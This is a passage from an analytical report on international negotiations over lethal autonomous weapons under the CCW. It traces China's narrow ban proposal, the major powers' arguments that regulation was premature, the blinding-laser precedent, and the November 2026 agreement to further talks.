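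The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in technology, and that the clause was part of customary law. Russia agreed in 2015 that it was customary law. By Wareham's account, Russia also said that the clause provided "a very significant barrier" to limiting the development of LAWS. Read literally, this means the clause hinders restrictions, which seems to conflict with its purpose. More likely, Russia meant that the clause was a barrier to development, and an interpreter or note-taker muddled the sentence. Wareham seems to have understood it that way, because she cited Russia's interest in the clause as a sign that states would have to answer the question of public conscience.

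The American objection is a good argument against the claim that the weapons are already illegal because people dislike them. It is a weaker argument against a new treaty, because states can ban a weapon they find abhorrent even if no existing principle requires it. Greece thought the clause was the only legal principle that could express its ethical concern, but doubted that it was enough to produce new binding rules.

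Russia's reading did not commit it to such rules either. A government that sees customary law as a serious barrier can argue that a treaty would add little, and Russia has since resisted one. In November 2025 it voted against a UN resolution, backed by 156 states, to complete the elements of a possible instrument on LAWS, according to the Lieber Institute. A year later, at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is written from a pro-treaty standpoint.

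### China: critical of the weapons, vague about the ban

China raised several concerns about autonomous weapons, so it does not fit well among the powers sceptical of a ban, even though it did not join the list of countries calling for one before 2017. In 2014 a Chinese delegate, speaking personally, responded to Arkin by worrying that "we're trying to design even more lethal ways of killing". In 2015 China called the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" by such weapons "worrisome", and said it was better to take precautions than to deal with the aftermath. It also feared that the weapons would upset the strategic balance, because developing countries would not have them and would become their victims.

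China also challenged the opponents of a ban. After the lawyers Boothby and Jensen had argued against one in 2015, it asked them to explain the disadvantages of banning weapons and objected that some of their examples were "not comparable to autonomous weapons". Later in the session it asked again about the "downside of a ban". These questions did not amount to a position, but sceptics of a ban seldom ask its critics to justify themselves. The next day China argued nearly the opposite of Britain and the United States, saying that states could not assume existing humanitarian law automatically covered the weapons, since that assumption might legitimise them.

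In 2016 China repeated what it described as its 2015 proposal "to preemptively ban certain evil weapons". Wareham's 2015 report contains no proposal in those words, and her 2016 report does not specify which weapons China meant. China also declined to define LAWS that week and instead asked whether states could agree on the weapons' functions, targets and scenarios of use. Wareham complained that China, and to a lesser extent Russia, had spent much of the meeting reacting to others without revealing its own position.

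China became more explicit that December in its *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). It doubted that LAWS could distinguish civilians from soldiers and said that they could not make proportionate decisions. It also argued that they would make war cheaper and more frequent. Because China thought national weapons reviews could not resolve these concerns, it supported a binding protocol on how states use LAWS, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

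None of the other five powers had gone as far as China in the 2014–2016 meetings. But China's offer concerned only use, whereas Algeria had called in April for a prohibition that also covered design, development, testing and transfer. China also insisted on agreeing on a definition before discussing anything else, and rejected both "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague to describe the human role. Until China said which weapons it meant, other governments could not tell how much it was offering to give up.

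### How the later definition narrowed the ban

*China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) describes a new Chinese position paper from April 2018 that listed five characteristics of LAWS. A few days later, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

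China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, those with all five characteristics, and national regulation of "acceptable" ones. The ban would be narrow. For example, it would not cover the radar-hunting munition that fell outside the British definition.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the 2022 paper | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
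| Lethality | A sufficient lethal payload and means | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably, since nobody intervenes after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | Only if it has no abort link |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only matching radars |
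| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, it works from a fixed list |

A weapon that lacks even one of the characteristics falls outside the ban, and the munition lacks at least two. A designer could exempt a far more dangerous weapon by adding an off switch. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop, so the ban would mostly cover machines that no sensible army would build. China wrote that the list was not exhaustive, but if a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, any addition would narrow the ban further.

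China's scheme also leaves some weapons in neither category. Acceptable weapons must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A radar-hunting munition without an abort link does not meet these requirements, but it is not indiscriminate enough to be banned. China did not explain what should happen to such weapons.

Kania thought that such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising other autonomous weapons, and suggested that China might want to pressure democracies whose publics care more about the issue. She noted that the Chinese military's dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Her evidence on motive is indirect. She also argued that a military so attached to centralised command was unlikely to release machines it could not control.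 This suggests that China may sincerely dislike the weapons it offered to ban, and it would lose little by giving them up whatever its motive.

China kept the five criteria through the 2025 talks, according to the Lieber Institute. That October it said it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and in November it abstained on the resolution that Russia opposed. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW meeting that month, called for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns but mentioned neither a ban nor a new binding instrument on LAWS.

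## Conduct in the negotiations and the claim that rules were premature

China did not specify which weapons it wanted to ban, and none of the meetings had the power to ban any. Between 2013 and 2016 the parties to the CCW decided only whether to continue the talks, in what format and for how long. They decided by consensus, so every power either supported each step or did not block it. Several of the powers were reluctant to go further and said that doing so would be "premature", a word they used for at least four different arguments.

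### The mandates of 2013 and 2014

When Christof Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, Britain, France and the United States were among the states that wanted the CCW to take up the subject, according to Wareham. The forum suited them because its consensus rule gave each of them a veto. France then did most to start the process. Its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed talks in "an appropriate disarmament forum" that October, and he chaired the CCW annual meeting that adopted a mandate on 15 November.

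The mandate set aside four days the following May for talks about "emerging technologies" relevant to LAWS. It asked only for a report by the chair and did not mention rules or recommendations. China later objected that NGOs had called it "hesitant" about the decision to adopt this mandate, and said it had "vigorously contributed" to that decision.

No state opposed further talks at the end of the 2014 meeting. Britain and the United States wanted them to stay informal, India did not object to keeping the same mandate, and Russia said that any further work should keep the existing format. That November, Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, asked for at least five days of informal discussion in 2015. He thought it "premature to decide" where the talks should lead, but suggested a consensus document on weapons reviews in time for the 2016 Review Conference.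 The United States therefore considered it too early to aim for a treaty but was willing to plan a non-binding text. CCW states agreed to a second five-day informal meeting.

### The dispute over format in 2015

By April 2015 at least a dozen states wanted to replace the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The American delegation, which Wareham recorded as "flexible" between the two formats, pointed out that states had spent only nine days on the subject. Britain asked for another informal meeting and was "not convinced" of the value of new guidelines or legislation. France wanted to renew the mandate as it stood. India supported France and was "cautious" about a GGE, while Russia took no position on a GGE. China said the work was at an "initial stage" and wanted more developing countries to take part.

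Germany had proposed that states begin by sharing information about their national policies and weapons reviews. China, India, Russia and Belarus all called a focus on transparency premature, but for different reasons. Russia said that nobody had fully defined the subject, and doubted that countries developing the technology would disclose it and give up a commercial and competitive advantage. India feared that talking only about transparency would legitimise production of the weapons. A state could also call a measure premature because it wanted a stronger one. Cuba, for example, wanted a ban and thought that states should first agree on what the weapons were.

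In November, states settled the format question by agreeing to a third informal meeting under nearly the same mandate, adding only that the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Review Conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* lists China among the states that wanted more formal talks, along with Austria, Mexico, the Netherlands and others. Russia opposed this, saying that "for the time being we deal with virtual technology" without "any operating models". Britain asked for NGOs to be excluded from an informal consultation, but no other state supported the request.

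In *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting*, Goose complained that opponents of a GGE had given no reasons beyond vague statements that it would be premature. The complaint was unfair to Russia, which gave a reason at the same meeting, but fairer to Britain, whose argument that existing law was sufficient had little to do with the format of the talks.

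### The 2016 recommendations and the GGE

When the third meeting opened in April 2016, most states explicitly supported a GGE and none spoke against it, so they argued instead about what the group would do. According to Wareham, the resulting recommendations asked the group to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". It would identify the characteristics of LAWS, draft a working definition, and consider compliance with humanitarian law, ethics, arms races, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and cyber risks. The text used the phrase "appropriate human involvement" for the human role, which Biontino called a "rapprochement" between the American phrase and the campaigners' one. The compromise let both sides keep their own interpretations.

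States put off deciding how long the group would meet, although a total of about six weeks over 2017 and 2018 had wide support. Neither China nor Russia blocked the text. In the closing plenary China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. Russia called the recommendations "informal" and said they would not prejudge the Review Conference. It still considered more formal discussions premature, because the week had shown "divergent and conflicting positions" on what the subject was.

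When the Review Conference created the GGE that December, Russia did not block a step that it had called premature eight months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the step posed little risk to Russia, since the GGE could not negotiate a treaty and Russia would have a veto over any later mandate. Blocking the group could have been riskier, because Mexico had already said that negotiations need not take place in the CCW, and the recommendations left room for discussions "in other fora". Russia did not give this explanation itself; it is inferred from Russia's incentives.

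### France and India

France started the process but then resisted setting a goal for it. In 2014 it said that a fully autonomous lethal system would conflict with permanent human control, but that it was premature to take a definitive stand while the advantages and disadvantages were "still ill-defined". In 2015 it said it had no plans for weapons that open fire autonomously. It also said it was "too early to say" whether LAWS could comply with humanitarian law, because much would depend on where a commander used them.

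By 2016 France had changed its argument, saying that it was premature to discuss a preventive ban because humanitarian law already provided the relevant standard. This reason has little to do with timing. Ignorance about a weapon may end as the technology develops, but if existing law is enough, a ban will be just as unnecessary in ten years. France added that it could not consider developing or using LAWS unless they could comply with the law in a complex environment. This was a real condition, but France could still acquire the weapons if it judged that they met it.

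India's caution is harder to explain, because many of its concerns were reasons to act. In 2014 it warned that only a few states would have LAWS and that this advantage would make those states more willing to use force. It also remarked that some countries developing LAWS actively supported the CCW, which "leads to interesting questions". In 2016 it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if evenly matched opponents used LAWS.

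India seems to have worried more about adopting a bad rule than about delay. It wanted controls that would not widen the technology gap between states, and it insisted that the way states framed the debate would affect the outcome. It distrusted "meaningful human control" and weapons reviews as a basis for the work. India also had a constructive reason for opposing a GGE in 2015. It thought delegations had heard enough from outside experts and needed more time to find common ground among themselves. That October, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015), India asked states to assess how the spread of LAWS would affect international security, as well as whether the weapons were legal. The weakness of India's approach was that the technology gap could grow while the talks continued.

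### Four arguments for waiting

Russia argued that states should not regulate "virtual technology", meaning weapons that do not exist. Canada had made a milder version of this point in 2014, when it called the deliberations "rather speculative" but still useful. China asked that year how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not yet exist.

In 2016, Egypt asked why it was difficult to ban LAWS first if everyone agreed that they did not exist. A government gives up less when it has no stocks to destroy and no troops trained to use the weapon. The risk is that negotiators will wrongly predict what the weapon will be like and write a ban that fails to cover it. That risk depends partly on what states mean by LAWS. A representative of the Center for a New American Security told the 2015 meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. If the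 term covers those weapons, rules are not premature. If it covers only much more advanced machines, a ban would not take away anything armies now have, but it would remove a future option that the United States and Israel explicitly wanted to keep.

Several powers also argued that states could not regulate what they had not defined. Russia made this argument in 2015 and 2016, and Britain said it was too soon to ban something "we cannot define". The United States had gone further in 2014, calling it "imprudent if not impossible" to define LAWS at that point. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who spoke in 2015, thought that autonomy was straightforward to define and that definitions should not hold up an agreement.

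Gro Nystuen replied that negotiators usually settle definitions last. This refutes the claim that talks must wait for a definition, but it does not show that these talks would have succeeded. In one session in 2016, ten countries gave detailed definitions, which differed widely because each implied a different list of weapons to give up. Russia was right that the positions diverged, but it had declined to offer a definition itself, and a state that can cite disagreement as a reason to wait has little incentive to help resolve it. The lack of a definition was also a poor reason to oppose a GGE, since the group's proposed tasks included drafting a definition.

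France's point in 2014 about ill-defined advantages and disadvantages was a separate and better argument. The United States likewise wanted states to consider the full consequences of different approaches before choosing one. Heyns and Heigo Sato, a Japanese academic, answered at the same meeting that the precautionary principle was relevant, meaning that uncertainty about a serious harm is not a reason to delay preventing it. Uncertainty is a reason to avoid a permanent ban, which might rule out a weapon that would have saved lives, but it is equally a reason not to put the weapons into service. A moratorium would have addressed both concerns, and Austria proposed something close to one in 2014 when it called on states to freeze current programmes and start no new ones. None of the powers that cited uncertainty took up the idea.

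The fourth argument was that rules might hinder civilian robotics. The United States and South Korea raised this in 2014, and the Czech Republic said it would be difficult to prohibit research on autonomous weapons because civilian work was so closely related. The Czech delegate suggested banning certain operations instead. The Czech Republic could accept a ban on search-and-destroy missions without human involvement, but not one on air defence.

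Russell said in 2015 that a ban would not inhibit beneficial uses of AI. That July, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban, although their field had the most to lose from careless restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to delegates, proposed to prohibit research only if its results could serve no other purpose or its explicit aim was a fully autonomous weapon. Such a rule would not affect self-driving cars. Its weakness is that it could restrict too little, rather than too much as South Korea feared, because a weapons developer could describe the same software as civilian. The worry about civilian robotics is therefore the least convincing of the four arguments.

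### The blinding laser precedent

Supporters of a ban had one example of the CCW acting in advance. The Red Cross held four expert meetings on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991, and the treaty's First Review Conference adopted a protocol against the lasers in 1995, before any army had used them. Human Rights Watch noted that states had also disagreed then about whether existing law already prohibited the weapon. India and Sweden thought it did but still supported a protocol. Sweden did so because it thought a general principle was not enough to settle doubts about a new weapon.

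The Czech Republic rejected the comparison in 2014. It asked whether states knew what they wanted to regulate, limit or ban, and said that this was "nothing like blinding lasers". The objection has some force. A blinding laser is a specific device that causes permanent blindness, so states could prohibit it and leave other military lasers alone. Autonomy is a way of controlling many kinds of weapon, some of them long in service. Blinding lasers were also close to full-scale production in 1995, so the negotiators knew what they were dealing with. Human Rights Watch acknowledged many differences but argued that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons made a ban more urgent. That argument does not answer the Czech question of whether states could draft one.

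The military incentives differed as well. The Red Cross said a blinding laser would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at its 1991 meeting expected rich countries to lose their lead within 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch thought this had helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. The AI researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become similarly cheap and common. But Collin Koh, who spoke on naval systems in 2016, thought most nations would be unable to afford them. A major power that believed him could expect to keep its advantage for longer, and so had less reason to accept a ban.

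The precedent therefore shows that the CCW can ban a weapon before anyone uses it, despite disagreement about existing law, though a ban on autonomy may be harder to write. It also provides a benchmark for speed, since the process took about six years from the first expert meeting to the protocol.

### The decision of November 2026

Thirteen years after the first mandate, the powers were still arguing about whether to start negotiations. On 21 November 2026, CCW states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations, without success. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the result gave states two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional.

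About 100 countries had wanted binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which attributed the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition in particular. In 2015 Russia justified its resistance by calling the technology "virtual", which it no longer is. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently had already seen some use in conflict zones, though not widely. Russia may have been sincere in 2015 and found other reasons to resist since, but the existence of the weapons has not made it more willing to accept rules.

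The American position has changed less. In 2014 the United States was ready to plan a non-binding text on weapons reviews but thought it too early to aim for a treaty, and in 2026 it still opposed moving quickly to binding rules. ABC News reported that the United States, like Russia, wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. If that was the main objection, more years of talks would not resolve it.
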